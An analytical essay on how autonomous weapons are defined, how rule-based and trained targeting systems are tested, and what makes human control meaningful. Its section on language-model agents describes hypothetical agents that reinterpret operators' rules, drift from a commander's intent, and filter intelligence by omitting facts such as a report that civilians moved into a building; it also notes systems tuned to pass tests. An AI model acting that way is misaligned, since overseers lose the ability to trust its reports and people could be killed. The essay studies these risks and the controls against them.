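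A pressure mine does no reasoning. Taddeo and Blanchard put it below even automated systems, in a class of "automatic" agents that react to a trigger and pursue no goal. The ICRC stresses that whoever lays the mine doesn't choose who will step on it. The directive excludes mines, but Work includes the CAPTOR, a deep-water mine from 1979, in his account of autonomous weapons. It was anchored to the ocean floor, where it listened for submarines, filtered out surface ships, and released a homing torpedo when it detected a hostile submarine.

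The Mk-24 torpedo, nicknamed Fido, first saw combat in May 1943. Aircraft dropped it against German submarines, and it used underwater microphones around its middle to steer towards the sound of a submarine. This was a fixed response to sound, and the Pentagon classes such weapons as semi-autonomous because a person picks the target first. The ICRC's classification is less clear. Its exclusion for weapons that merely lock on to a predefined target would cover a torpedo dropped after a submarine that the crew had watched dive. But the torpedo detected only noise and could not confirm that it came from that submarine. In its 2016 paper, the ICRC attributed some autonomy to torpedoes that find a target after crews fire them into an area.

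Radar-hunting munitions such as the Harpy and ships' guns such as the Phalanx are the clearest examples of simple machines that count as autonomous by function. The Harpy relies on a stored library of signals, and air-defence weapons with automatic modes have generally used simple rules too. An engineer could explain in advance exactly what either weapon would do with a given signal, but the operator chooses only a class of target. The Phalanx falls in the supervised category because its operator can interrupt it.

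The results are reversed for the drone. Earlier versions of the Switchblade 600, a US loitering munition, could pursue a selected target even after losing the radio link. If a drone like this follows its target with a trained image-recognition model, nobody can list every image that it will treat as the same vehicle. Under the functional definitions, this does not matter because the pilot picked the vehicle. A case between the two would arise if the vehicle drove behind a building and the drone followed a similar one that came out on the other side. The software would then in effect have chosen a new target, although the pilot never meant it to.

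The language-model agent does by far the most reasoning of the six. It might read intelligence reports, search databases, weigh conflicting evidence and propose ten targets, and no written rule would explain why it omitted an eleventh. But neither functional definition covers it as long as it only proposes targets. If it is part of a weapon system, the directive allows that system to point out possible targets to an operator and still count as semi-autonomous.

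This result is awkward because the agent may influence who dies more than the ship's gun does. Switzerland's definition would probably include the agent, because it covers weapon systems that replace a person, even partly, in tasks that the law of war governs. UNIDIR objects that the definition might also cover almost every weapon now in use. It identifies another loophole in what engineers call a system of systems. If the agent's list goes straight to drones that attack whatever is on it, the combination selects and engages targets with nobody involved, even though the agent applies no force and the drones choose no targets.

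### What "select" means

Roff thinks the US definition depends on an unclear word, "select". "Is it 'detect' or 'select'?" she asked in Conn's article. As Taddeo and Blanchard explain her objection, if selecting doesn't include detecting, readers may assume that a person does the detecting and overlook the problems of leaving it to a machine.

UNIDIR found two meanings of "select" that matter more. Under the first, a person selects the targets by putting the targets' signatures in a library, so a weapon that only searches for matches does not select, and hardly any weapon would. Under the second, selecting means choosing among the objects present at the time of the attack, which many weapons do. UNIDIR also pointed out that the ICRC's older definition was circular, since it explained "select" as "search for or detect, identify, track, select".

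The 2023 directive offers a partial answer. It defines target selection as identifying an individual target or a specific group for engagement, and a general class doesn't count as a specific group. Filling a library with radar signatures is therefore not selection. The ICRC's 2026 account relies less on the word, because it describes how sensor readings trigger the strike and what the user can't know beforehand. That seems the better approach, because it replaces a dispute over the meaning of "select" with the factual question of whether anyone had picked out this object before the weapon attacked it.

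In Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (2026), Tan describes a case that the directive doesn't settle. A brigade launches a drone swarm at a formation of tanks that scouts saw 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered to find cover. The directive doesn't make clear whether the swarm may hunt for them one by one, or whether doing so would still count as attacking the group that the commander approved.

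### Definitions that no weapon meets

Some governments have avoided borderline cases by defining autonomous weapons very narrowly, as the UK did by requiring that a machine understand intent. Under a 2018 Chinese definition, which Taddeo and Blanchard reproduce, the weapon must be lethal, act without human control throughout its task, be impossible to stop, kill regardless of the circumstances, and learn in ways that exceed human expectations. The law of war already prohibits indiscriminate weapons, so a ban limited to weapons with all five features would add very little. France's 2016 definition required that the weapon have no link to the chain of command, and France said that no such weapon existed. The Dutch definition of 2017 was less futuristic, but it covered only weapons that people cannot stop after launch.

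A narrow definition directs attention to the weapons that worry people most, and it reassures governments that agreeing to a definition won't call their existing missile defences into question. Taddeo and Blanchard grant that it might also allow rules about future weapons to be in place before the technology exists. But they object, as Wyatt does to the British wording, that such a definition leaves out the weapons states are actually developing.

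UNIDIR proposes that states first agree on a broad description of autonomous weapons, then decide which of them need rules. The ICRC takes roughly this approach. It calls close-in guns autonomous but wants states to restrict such weapons, and to prohibit only those that are too unpredictable or that target people. Any fear a government still has that the label alone will damage a weapon's reputation is a political concern and has little bearing on whether the description is accurate.

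### Able to act alone, but under orders not to

Tan's main criticism is about weapons that could act alone but count as semi-autonomous only because of a military's doctrine. One example is the Altius, a drone made by the US company Anduril that can recognise and track targets and coordinate with other drones. Anduril has advertised it with an operator "on the loop", but its chief executive said in 2023 that the operator makes the final decision to attack or abort. A drone that could plausibly be an autonomous weapon was thus reportedly in use as a semi-autonomous one.

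The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that *can* select and engage targets by itself, and a semi-autonomous weapon as one that is *intended* to engage only targets an operator has selected. A drone that can attack alone, but whose operators have orders never to use that ability, seems to meet both definitions.

One reply is that the directive's rules do depend on a weapon's modes of operation. A weapon with both autonomous and semi-autonomous modes generally needs approval from senior officials before development and again before fielding, with some exceptions such as the supervised defence of ships and bases. But semi-autonomous weapons are exempt only if they have no mode in which they are "intended to function" autonomously, so the classification still depends on intention. Another reply is that doctrine affects what happens, because soldiers who must approve each attack are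 doing something different from soldiers who launch the same drone and let it attack without further approval.

Both replies have some merit, but a military can change its orders much faster than its equipment. Outsiders may also be unable to tell which orders applied. Just Security cites the Kargu-2, a Turkish drone. A 2021 UN report linked it to attacks on retreating forces in Libya that were carried out without a data connection to an operator. Some analysts concluded that the drone had been fully autonomous, but its manufacturer disputes this. It would help to record what a weapon can do separately from what its users are permitted to let it do. In 2026 the White House ordered the Pentagon to revise the directive. Tan wants the Pentagon to use the revision to clarify how its categories apply to current weapons, but sees no need to replace the categories.

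### Choosing a definition

An engineer who has to predict or test a weapon needs a definition based on reasoning, because the functional sense of "autonomous" covers both a pressure plate and a neural network, which need very different tests. Taddeo and Blanchard similarly object that the US and ICRC definitions don't mention whether a weapon adapts. The ICRC addresses adaptation elsewhere in its 2026 paper, arguing that weapons whose functioning changes after activation would probably be indiscriminate.

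A functional definition is more useful to a lawyer or commander who wants to know where human choice stops. The ICRC's definition is more useful for drafting a treaty because it covers both simple and advanced weapons and identifies what the user doesn't know. The American definition suits a department that has to sort thousands of weapons, most of which already home in on targets that someone picked. A government can at least use a very demanding definition, like the French one, to show other states which future weapons it has in mind.

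The directive uses both approaches. Function determines whether a weapon is autonomous. But the directive also requires a new senior review if engineers change an approved weapon's algorithms so much that it falls outside what officials approved, even if it still selects and engages the same kinds of target.

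## What can be predicted and tested in each kind of system

If the captain leaves the ship's gun on automatic overnight, nobody will approve each shot. The captain then controls the gun mostly by predicting what it will do and switching it on only where that is acceptable. Prediction also matters with an officer in the loop, because an officer who can't tell when the computer is likely to be wrong has little basis for overruling it. In *The Black Box, Unlocked*, Holland Michel (2020) writes that AI should do what people expect, and for reasons they can understand.

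Written rules can help the captain predict how the gun will respond to a particular aircraft. Tests of a trained model mostly give an error rate, which helps the captain predict how often the gun will make a mistake over thousands of aircraft.

### Checking written rules

A rule might mark an aircraft as hostile if it is closing at more than 200 metres per second, is below 3,000 metres and has a silent transponder. An engineer can test all eight combinations of these three yes-or-no conditions, only one of which should produce the label "hostile". The engineer then tries values at the edges, such as 199, 200 and 201 metres per second, because programmers easily confuse "more than" with "at least". The engineer also needs to check how the program handles missing data. If the radar reports no altitude and the program records that as zero, the aircraft counts as below 3,000 metres.

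*Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) describes the general methods. Testers group inputs that should produce the same kind of behaviour, try one from each group, and concentrate on the boundaries between groups. Checking every combination of conditions soon becomes impossible as conditions are added. A computer that checks a million combinations a second would need about a second for a program with 20 yes-or-no conditions, but more than 36,000 years for one with 60. Engineers therefore often test every pair or triple of conditions, on the assumption that most faults involve only a few at once.

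Sometimes they can calculate the failure rate without running any trials, by working out which paths through the program lead to a failure and adding up the probabilities of the inputs that follow those paths. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) calls this the symbolic approach. Suppose 1 in 100 airliners near the ship flies fast and low enough to meet the rule's first two conditions, and 1 in 1,000 of those has a broken transponder. The rule will then mislabel 1 airliner in 100,000. That figure is only as accurate as the two estimates, and reading the code can't show whether the radar measures speed correctly.

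### Sampling a trained model

Engineers can't tell from a trained model's weights how it will label an airliner, so they have to try it on examples. They usually collect labelled data, split it at random, train the model on one part and test it on the other (*Technical Risks of (Lethal) Autonomous Weapons Systems*, 2025). They keep the test data out of training because a model can do well on examples it has already seen without learning anything that applies to new ones.

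For the ship, testers would then fix the model's weights and the score at which the display shows a warning, and count two kinds of error separately: harmless aircraft that the model labels hostile, and attackers that it misses. A test using only harmless aircraft is easy to pass because the developer can raise the warning score until the false alarms disappear, but the model will then miss more attackers. *Zero-failure testing of binary classifiers* (2024) considers the related possibility that developers have already tuned a system to pass the test.

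A random split also can't test a system under conditions missing from the data. If the navy recorded all its radar traces in summer, both halves contain only summer traces, so the test can't show how well the system works in winter.

### How many clean trials are enough

Suppose the model mislabels harmless aircraft at an unknown rate *p*, and that the trials are independent and representative of the aircraft it will meet. The chance of getting through *n* trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)^*n*. To find the highest failure rate that a clean test leaves plausible, set that chance to 5% and solve for *p*:

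(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. Medical researchers call this the rule of three, and *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends it for drug trials in which nobody suffered a particular harm. After 300 trials without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 1 in 100. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 failure-free trials.

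The 95% means that a model that fails at least 1 time in 10,000 would have at most a 5% chance of getting through 30,000 trials without a failure. For 99% confidence, the engineers would need about 46,000 clean trials. If one trial fails, they need about 47,000 trials in total to support the original 95% claim. Assessors of the protection system at Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station, used the same 1-in-10,000 target, according to *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022).

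Even an error rate of 1 in 10,000 may be too high, because a ship that tracks 500 harmless aircraft a day would mislabel one about every 20 days.

At ten test flights a day, 30,000 flights would take more than eight years, so most trials have to use recordings or simulations. In *Safe and Effective* (2025), the think tank CNAS urged the Pentagon to give testers and contractors shared, validated simulation tools. If a simulator hasn't been validated against real flights, a successful test in it may show only that the model works in that simulator.

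The same arithmetic applies to a rule-based system if engineers test it without looking inside, but written rules have the advantage that engineers can also inspect them.

### What weakens a clean result

The trials may not be independent. If 30,000 radar traces come from 300 flights, and traces from the same flight tend to succeed or fail together, they may provide little more evidence than 300 independent trials. The bound would then be nearer 1 in 100 than 1 in 10,000. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) develops more cautious calculations for cases where assessors suspect that trials are correlated.

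A bound from tests over open water applies only to the mix of weather, traffic and radar clutter in those tests. If the ship moves into a fjord, that mix may change, and the tests don't establish a bound for the new conditions.

An adversary causes a worse problem, because the calculation holds only if inputs occur at random. A model that fails on 1 input in 100,000 has about a 74% chance of passing 30,000 random trials without an error. An enemy who finds an input that causes the failure can use it in every attack.

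Finally, the engineers may replace the model. Wood and Hamilton (2026), in *Winning by the Rules*, point out that militaries have good reasons to retrain models on recent battlefield data, but that testing one version can take longer than building the next. Even small changes to the data or training process can significantly alter a large model's behaviour, so engineers can't assume that the old version's 30,000 clean trials also apply to the new one.

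Repeated attempts at the test make it more likely that an unreliable system will pass by luck. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) describes the tempting practice of fixing a fault after a failure and restarting the count as though the failure had never happened. Suppose none of the fixes helps and every version fails 1 time in 10,000. Each version has a 5% chance of passing by luck, so after ten versions there is about a 40% chance that at least one has passed.

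### Rules that surprise their operators

Large rule-based systems can also be hard to predict. Suppose one rule on the ship stops the gun from firing at any track number that an officer has marked as friendly. Another deletes a track number when the radar loses an aircraft for ten seconds, and assigns a new one if the aircraft reappears. Both rules are sensible and would pass their own tests, but together they remove the protection from a friendly helicopter that flies behind an island and comes out again. A system with 200 rules has 19,900 pairs and about 1.3 million triples of rules that could interact in this way.

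Real exercises have produced similar surprises. *When Do You Know You Are a Clown?*, a critical Law in Action blog post about the defence company Anduril, describes a May 2025 exercise in which the US Navy tried to launch 30 uncrewed boats. The boats did not accept their inputs and began to idle by themselves, which sounds like a sensible response to a fault in one boat but made them a potential hazard to other vessels. The post doesn't establish whether hand-written rules caused the problem, so it is better evidence about complicated software than about rules in particular.

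A trained model in a narrow setting may be easier to predict than a rule-based system. For example, a model with fixed weights might watch a single harbour entrance, after engineers have tested it on 30,000 independent passages by the boats that normally use it. The harbour master could estimate its error rate better than that of a 200-rule system that nobody had tested as a whole. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025), a study of language models in military decisions, describes their outputs as inherently unpredictable but accepts that thorough evaluation can reduce the problem. Predictability therefore depends on a system's size and the variety of its surroundings, as well as on how it reaches decisions. Written rules are easier to correct after a failure, because an engineer can usually find the lines responsible.

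*Spotlight Session on Autonomous Weapons Systems at ICRC 34th International Conference* (2024) also argues that autonomous weapons can be highly reliable within a narrow range of lawful behaviours, but that a focus on predictability is unlikely to prevent many awful outcomes. This doubt is reasonable, because a pressure mine responds to a footstep entirely predictably, yet that does not protect a child who steps on it. Predicting a weapon's effects also requires knowing what it will encounter.

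### Limits on area, time and target type

A commander can influence what a weapon encounters without improving the weapon. In the Lieber Institute's *Addressing Uncertainty in the Use of Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2025), the law professor Charles Trumbull imagines a loitering munition that correctly identifies armoured vehicles 99% of the time but mistakes one school bus in ten for an armoured vehicle. He suggests using it at night, keeping it at least 500 feet from schools, and fitting a smaller warhead in built-up areas.

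To illustrate how much this could help, suppose a group of these munitions encounters 5 armoured vehicles and 50 school buses and attacks about five of each. Half of its attacks will hit buses. If only one bus is on the road, about 1 attack in 50 will, even though the software is equally accurate. The limit depends on the commander being right about where the buses are, and an evacuation by bus at night would make it much less useful.

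Time limits also make civilian harm easier to estimate. Trumbull gives the example of a weapon that searches for tanks for 24 hours over 100 square miles. It might find one in an empty field or in a crowded street, and the commander can't estimate the civilian harm without knowing which. The ICRC has proposed legal limits on how long, where and on what scale forces use autonomous weapons. These proposals are not binding, and a UN conference in November 2026 ended without a mandate to negotiate a treaty, as Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reported.

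Narrow limits also make testing more informative, since engineers can sample the conditions of one area in one season. Developers of driverless cars similarly specify the roads, weather and speeds they have designed a car for. Richard and colleagues recommend adapting this practice, but warn that a battlefield is harder to specify because an enemy is trying to change it.

### Agents and the commander's intent

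The systems described so far turn a set of sensor readings into a label or a shot. An agent built on a language model works in a loop. It takes an instruction in ordinary language, plans steps, uses tools such as databases and sensors, examines the results and plans again, keeping a memory as it goes. In June 2026 the Pentagon launched Agent Network, which will use agents to scan intelligence and operational systems and present options to commanders.

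*The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?* (Davidovic, 2026) argues that AI agents that combine battlefield data or manage battles break the link between what a commander intends and what happens. These agents take over initiative and interpretation, break goals into sub-goals, and change their behaviour as their memory changes. The data they rely on and pass on largely determines why one target is hit rather than another. Davidovic holds that human judgment can serve the purposes for which people demand it only if it helps explain the outcome. The paper calls an officer's final approval "window-dressing" if neither the developer's intent nor the commander's can explain the outcome.

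One reply is to confine the agent to a set area, time and type of target. How well this works depends on the premise.

An agent that takes initiative might send another drone, or accept a lower confidence level because it has a record of shade altering the colour of a similar vehicle. Davidovic argues that even if engineers write a rule for when to consult a person, the language model will interpret it. But engineers can avoid this by putting the limits in ordinary code between the agent and the weapon. That code could block any attack outside a set area or after a set hour, whatever the agent had concluded. Richard and colleagues discuss checks of this kind, and Davidovic also recommends components that no language model interprets. Limits on area and time suit this approach because the code needs only a position and a clock. A limit to tanks is weaker if the agent supplies the label "tank",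 because the code can check only that the label is there.

Goals are harder to confine. An agent told to maintain air superiority over a sector might create sub-goals for surveillance and interception, then reorder them when a new radar track appears. Limits can keep it inside the sector, but they can't show that it understood the order. Richard and colleagues point out that a change of priorities prompted by new intelligence may look the same from outside as one caused by misreading the commander. A very narrow target type leaves less to misread, but an agent that may attack only radars on a stored list does the same job as the Harpy and hardly needs a language model.

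An agent with memory can respond differently to situations that look identical to its operator. In one of Richard and colleagues' scenarios, a system carries a picture of shipping from one watch to the next, and the relieving officer cannot tell which parts the system observed and which it inferred. A time limit would help if engineers restored the tested memory after every mission. This would keep the system closer to the version they tested, but would remove much of the reason for giving it memory.

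The limits help least with the choice of data. Davidovic compares the agent to a police officer who tells a prosecutor that a suspect was nearby and owned the right type of gun, but leaves out an alibi supported by video. The prosecutor files the charge, but the officer's omission explains the mistake. Similarly, an agent could stay within all three limits by proposing a building of a permitted type, in the permitted area and at the permitted time, while omitting a report that a family had moved in.

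However, the person doing the filtering in this analogy is human, and commanders have always relied on staff to decide what to tell them. If filtering alone broke the link with intent, human staffs would already have broken it. Staff officers and agents still differ. *Meaningful Human Command* (2026) describes how a subordinate's freedom to act within a commander's intent depends on training, common culture and trust. It is hard to verify that a machine operates under the same influences and norms, so the difference is partly a lack of evidence, which better testing could reduce.

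The premise about explanation is also quite demanding. A commander who launches a Harpy can't say beforehand which radar it will hit, but the commander's choices explain why it attacks radars in that area. Davidovic accepts that human control can reduce the risks of weapons that recognise objects. If an agent-guided weapon is tightly limited, intent can still explain where and when it attacks, and roughly what. Davidovic's conclusion is therefore too strong for a tightly confined weapon, but much more convincing for an agent that filters intelligence across a whole campaign.

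The 3/*n* calculation is also less reliable for agents. Each step affects the next, so an early mistake can spoil everything that follows. If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time and the errors are independent, only about 61% of 50-step runs will contain no error. An agent that has accumulated a week of memories also differs somewhat from the system that engineers tested, even though its software version hasn't changed.

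Richard and colleagues reviewed 240 documented testing practices and found eight assumptions behind them, all of which agents weaken. They conclude that testers can still support narrower claims, for example about a defined mission, rules that software enforces during use, or how much behaviour varies between runs. They ran no experiments, and classified programmes may have better methods than the public record shows.

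### Test results from 2025 and 2026

The US Air Force's DASH experiments compared AI planning tools with human staff. In DASH-2, the tools produced ten attack plans in about eight seconds, while people took about 16 minutes to produce three. Some of the AI plans would not have worked, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025). The errors were subtle, such as failing to choose the right sensor for the weather. The official account, the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*, said the software was about as accurate as people. In one case, one change to an algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70% to more than 90%, so test results can quickly go out of date.

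Two companies each generated more than 6,000 solutions, but to only about 20 problems. For predicting how a tool would handle a new problem, this is closer to 20 trials than 6,000. Even a perfect result on 20 problems would show only that the failure rate was below about 14%.

In DASH-3, the best tool's plans were viable 97% of the time, against 48% for people, who typically took about 19 minutes, Henley reports in *Human-machine teaming in battle management*. The organisers added the effects of weather by hand because the simulation couldn't fully include them. Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* (2026) adds that the scenarios were deliberately outside the human planners' normal training, and that the winning company had carefully cleaned up its input data. None of the tools was ready for operational use. The colonel in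 charge said that his team saw no hallucinations, meaning made-up or irrelevant outputs, but 3/*n* can't be calculated because neither account gives the number of outputs checked.

In the US Navy's 2025 trials of drone boats, software faults led drones to collide and a support boat to capsize, throwing its captain into the water, according to the OECD's *US Navy's Autonomous Drone Fleet Faces AI Failures and Accidents During Testing* (2025). TechCentral.ie's *Software glitches plague US Navy drone programme* (2025) also cites human error and a need for better coordination between onboard and external software. A component can pass its own tests and still fail when it has to work with other software. The Pentagon later paused a contract worth nearly $20 million with one of the software suppliers, as Jeans reported for Reuters.

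The Pentagon has cut back its ability to find such problems. *Top DOD weapons testers challenged by next-generation warfare* (Bertuca, 2025) describes how the Pentagon's operational test office was already reporting in January 2025 that testers lacked suitable facilities, tools and expertise for technologies such as AI. That May, the defense secretary ordered cuts that reduced the office's civilian posts from 126, of which 106 were filled, to 30. The office also removed 90 of the 173 programmes on its oversight list. These figures come from a Government Accountability Office review described in Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026). Some of the 90 had been cancelled or merged, so the number overstates the loss of oversight. But the remaining staff told the reviewers that they had to cover more programmes, weapons outside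 their expertise, or both.

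## What would make human control meaningful

In *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*, Horowitz and Scharre (2015) use an example to show how little a person's presence can add. A person sits in a room with a light bulb and a button, under orders to press the button whenever the light comes on. Each press fires a weapon. The human is in the loop because the weapon never fires until someone presses the button, but if a light sensor and a switch replaced the person, the weapon would fire at exactly the same targets.

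### What the person at the button lacks

Most obviously, the person lacks information about what the weapon is pointing at and what turned the light on. They don't need to see the target directly, though. A fighter pilot who fires at an aircraft beyond visual range relies entirely on sensors and computers, and Horowitz and Scharre still consider the pilot in control. The pilot combines the readings with knowledge of the missile, the possible targets and the wider situation to judge whether this particular shot is lawful and appropriate.

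Information is of little use without time to think about it. *The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026) quotes a former operator of the C-RAM, a US Army gun that shoots down incoming rockets and mortar rounds. The operator only presses a button to authorise the weapon to track and destroy the projectile. The former operator says this starts to reach the limits of how quickly people can react.

An officer with a clear display and five minutes to decide may still lack competence. If the officer doesn't know that the ship's model often mistakes business jets for strike aircraft, a score of 0.93 will look more convincing than it should.

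The person at the button also has no power to refuse. Even if they somehow knew that the target was an airliner, they would have to disobey orders to spare it. A formal right to refuse wouldn't help much if superiors punished every refusal or the software treated silence as consent.

### How the phrase arose

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from Article 36, a British campaign group. In 2013 the UK government told parliament that the operation of weapons would always be under human control. But in its 2011 military doctrine, the government had said that letting an unmanned aircraft fire based on its own sensors would be "only a small technical step" and could be legal. Article 36's *Killer Robots* (2013) argued that the government's promise meant little until someone specified what control involved.

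The group Article 36 proposed three requirements. The operator and the planners need adequate information about the target area, the reason for suggesting each target, the aims of the mission and the weapon's likely effects. A person has to start the attack with a positive action. The people who assess the information and carry out the attack have to be accountable for the outcome. The group wanted these requirements to apply to each individual attack. One attack could include several targets, but control would stop being meaningful if a weapon carried out a series of attacks that each needed fresh thought about the target and its surroundings.

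The person at the button takes a positive action every time, so requiring a positive action adds little control without the requirement about information. Article 36's own *Memorandum for delegates to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW)* (2013), written seven months later, used a version of the button case to argue that a person in or on the loop does not guarantee control.

Other organisations then wrote their own lists, which differ mainly in how much a person must know and whether anyone must be able to stop an attack once it has begun. ICRAC in the table is the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, another campaign group.

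| Proposal | What the person must know | Must someone be able to stop the attack? |
|---|---|---|
| Article 36, 2013 | "Adequate" information about the target, its surroundings and the effects | Not stated |
| ICRAC, 2014 | Everything relevant about the target area, including changes since planning | Yes |
| Horowitz and Scharre, 2015 | Enough to judge whether the attack is lawful | No |
| Article 36, 2016 | Accurate information about the aim, the technology and the setting | Yes, there must be a potential to intervene in time |
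| ICRC, 2017 | Enough about the weapon, its surroundings and how they interact | Yes |

Horowitz and Scharre object that the control ICRAC describes has hardly ever existed in war. People have attacked without full knowledge of the target area since at least the invention of the catapult, and they could never call back a rock once it was thrown. If a definition rules out most weapons in history, we can't use it to identify what is new about autonomous ones. This is a good objection to requiring perfect knowledge, but a weaker one to requiring the power to stop an attack, because a rock lands within seconds and some autonomous weapons spend hours searching for a target.

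People also disagree about whether human control is a way to make sure that armed forces obey existing law or a separate requirement, which a weapon could fail even if its use complied fully with the law. Amoroso and Tamburrini observe in *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems* that even supporters of a human control requirement have not settled what it should contain.

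### Tracking and tracing

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, try to supply the theory that these lists lack, starting from an account of responsibility by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza. On this account, people are responsible for an action if the process that led to it responds to reasons and is their own. A man with a severe fear of going outdoors may see a strong reason to help an injured stranger in the street and still be unable to go, so the process behind his behaviour doesn't respond to that reason. A brainwashed person may respond to reasons, but those reasons are someone else's. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat a weapon, its crew and its procedures as one such process, and derive two conditions that it has to meet.

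They call one condition tracking. The system's behaviour has to change when the relevant facts change, and when the relevant human reasons change. To make this precise, they borrow from the philosopher Robert Nozick, who held that people know something only if they would not have believed it had it been false. For the ship, the test might be:

- If the approaching object were an attacker, the system would treat it as hostile.
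- If the object were not an attacker, the system would not treat it as hostile.

Both statements have to hold across a wide range of circumstances, including ones that never arise. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the example of a program that seemed to distinguish wolves from huskies but had learned to detect snow, because most of the wolf photographs had snow in the background. It would have labelled a husky in the snow a wolf. Similarly, a ship's gun could shoot down only missiles for a year and still fail the tracking condition, if it would have fired at an airliner had one come near.

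The system also has to respond to people's reasons. If the captain wants to shoot down attackers because there is a war, a ceasefire should change what the gun does. The reasons can be the operator's or those of someone else, such as a commander, a designer or a legislator.

The other condition, tracing, requires that at least one person involved in designing or using the system is able to understand what it can do and what effects it may have. That person must also be able to see that others may justly hold them to account for those effects. This understanding can come well before the harm. A drunk driver, for example, may be unable to drive safely at the moment of a crash, but is responsible because of an earlier choice to drink.

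The tracing condition is quite demanding because one person must have both kinds of understanding. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven imagine programmers who know a weapon's limits but assume that dealing with them is the commanders' job. The commanders accept responsibility but have had too little training and overestimate the weapon. The two groups together have the necessary understanding, but no one person has both kinds, so the condition is not met. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven regard this as a responsibility gap.

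### The button, a land mine and a defence gun

Whether the button case satisfies these conditions depends on what turns the light on. The weapon doesn't track the reasons of the person at the button, because they make no difference to what it does, but it could track someone else's. If an engineer has wired the light to a detector that reliably distinguishes missiles from everything else, and a commander who understands the detector and accepts responsibility has chosen where to use it, the arrangement could satisfy both conditions. Horowitz and Scharre's example shows that the person at the button lacks control, but leaves open whether anyone else has it.

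A pressure mine on a footpath fails the tracking condition badly. The soldiers who laid it wanted to stop enemy troops, but it would explode just as readily under a farmer, even after a peace agreement had removed every reason for it. Tracing is much easier to satisfy because the mine is so simple. The soldiers may know exactly what it does and that others may blame them for it, but that knowledge doesn't give them control over it.

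Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that people can improve tracking by changing the surroundings instead of the machine, as a city might do by giving driverless cars their own lanes. A guarded fence around the mine would improve tracking in this way, but only as long as someone maintained the fence.

The theory has the odd consequence that if the soldiers wanted to kill anyone who used the path, the mine would probably count as being under their control, because it would do what they wanted. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept a similar result for a commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon in an unlawful attack. They reply that meaningful control is necessary for using a weapon well but does not guarantee it. That seems right, since a commander without control over the weapon would be less clearly guilty.

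A supervised defence gun may satisfy both conditions in one place and fail in another. On the open sea in wartime, nearly everything that flies fast and low towards a ship may be a missile, so a gun that responds to speed and height is responding, more or less, to what the crew cares about. Beside a busy airport, it would be responding to the wrong property, as the wolf program did. The supervising officer can improve tracking by switching the gun off when friendly aircraft return, but probably can't do so in the last two seconds of an engagement. Tracing depends on whether the captain knows the gun's weaknesses, and a captain who has only seen it work may not know them.

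Horowitz and Scharre counted at least 30 countries with supervised defences of this kind. In their view, people control these systems through the rules for their use, the decision to switch them on, and the ability to switch them off.

The weakness of the tracking condition, which Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven acknowledge, is that people have to decide which reasons are relevant and how reliably a system must respond to them. Two people could agree on every fact about the gun, including its error rate, and still disagree about whether it is under meaningful control. The theory at least shows them where they disagree, unlike the phrase "human in the loop".

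### Which loop, and who is in it

The phrase "human in the loop" is unclear partly because people apply it to different decisions. DiNapoli, a US Army lawyer, gives the example of adaptive cruise control, which adjusts a car's speed to the traffic ahead. If the decision is how to drive the car, the driver is in the loop. If the decision is when to slow down, the software makes it and the driver is on the loop. The same problem arises with the uncrewed aircraft that the US Air Force is developing to fly beside piloted fighters. The pilot will call the plays, as an Air Force secretary put it, and the aircraft will carry them out. DiNapoli finds it tempting to describe this pilot as on the loop, but notes that a former NATO secretary general considers a person who only gives the initial order to be out of the loop.

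It is also unclear whose involvement counts. In August 2017 the US destroyer *John S. McCain* collided with a tanker near Singapore, and ten sailors died. The Navy blamed the crew, who had become confused about which station was steering the ship. The National Transportation Safety Board found that the design of the touch-screen steering system had made such mistakes more likely. DiNapoli uses the case to argue that talk of a human in the loop draws attention to operators and away from designers.

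If designers count as being in the loop, then even a mine has a human in the loop, and the term no longer excludes anything. DiNapoli cites the legal writer James Baker, who argues that with AI a human is always in the loop, because a human writes the code and chooses to deploy the system.

Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, trace some of the confusion to two everyday meanings of "loop". If a friend promises to keep you in the loop, you expect to receive information but probably won't have to do anything. An engineer's control loop, like the thermostat's, also sends instructions back to the machine. A supplier can put a person in the loop only in the first sense and let buyers assume that the person is in control. Wilson and colleagues call this humanwashing, by analogy with the "greenwashing" of products that harm the environment. Some protections in EU data law cover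 only decisions based solely on automated processing, which may also give organisations a reason to add a person in name only.

Any mention of a human in the loop raises some questions. Is the person helping to train the system, or taking part in its decisions once it is in use? What effect is the person supposed to have, and has anyone shown that the person has it? In the button example, the person has no effect. Finding out whether a trained officer reviewing a list of targets has the intended effect requires experiments and records of real decisions.

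Wilson and colleagues also argue that the loop is the wrong metaphor for most decision systems, because feedback about the outcome doesn't routinely reach the sources of the information. This criticism fits target-recommendation software better than the ship's gun, since an officer who approves a strike on a building may never learn who was inside. The gun does work in a loop, because it fires, checks the result and fires again if necessary.

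### Certification, command and design

Some writers would replace meaningful human control, or at least change who exercises it. Cummings has proposed "meaningful human certification", under which testers would have to establish before a weapon is used that it performs well enough for its task, and a person's approval of each shot would matter less. This deals with the button case, because the person at the button is unnecessary if testers have certified the detector behind the light and can't make the weapon safe if they haven't. But a certificate has the same limits as the tests behind it, so someone on the ship would still have to decide whether it applied to tonight's conditions.

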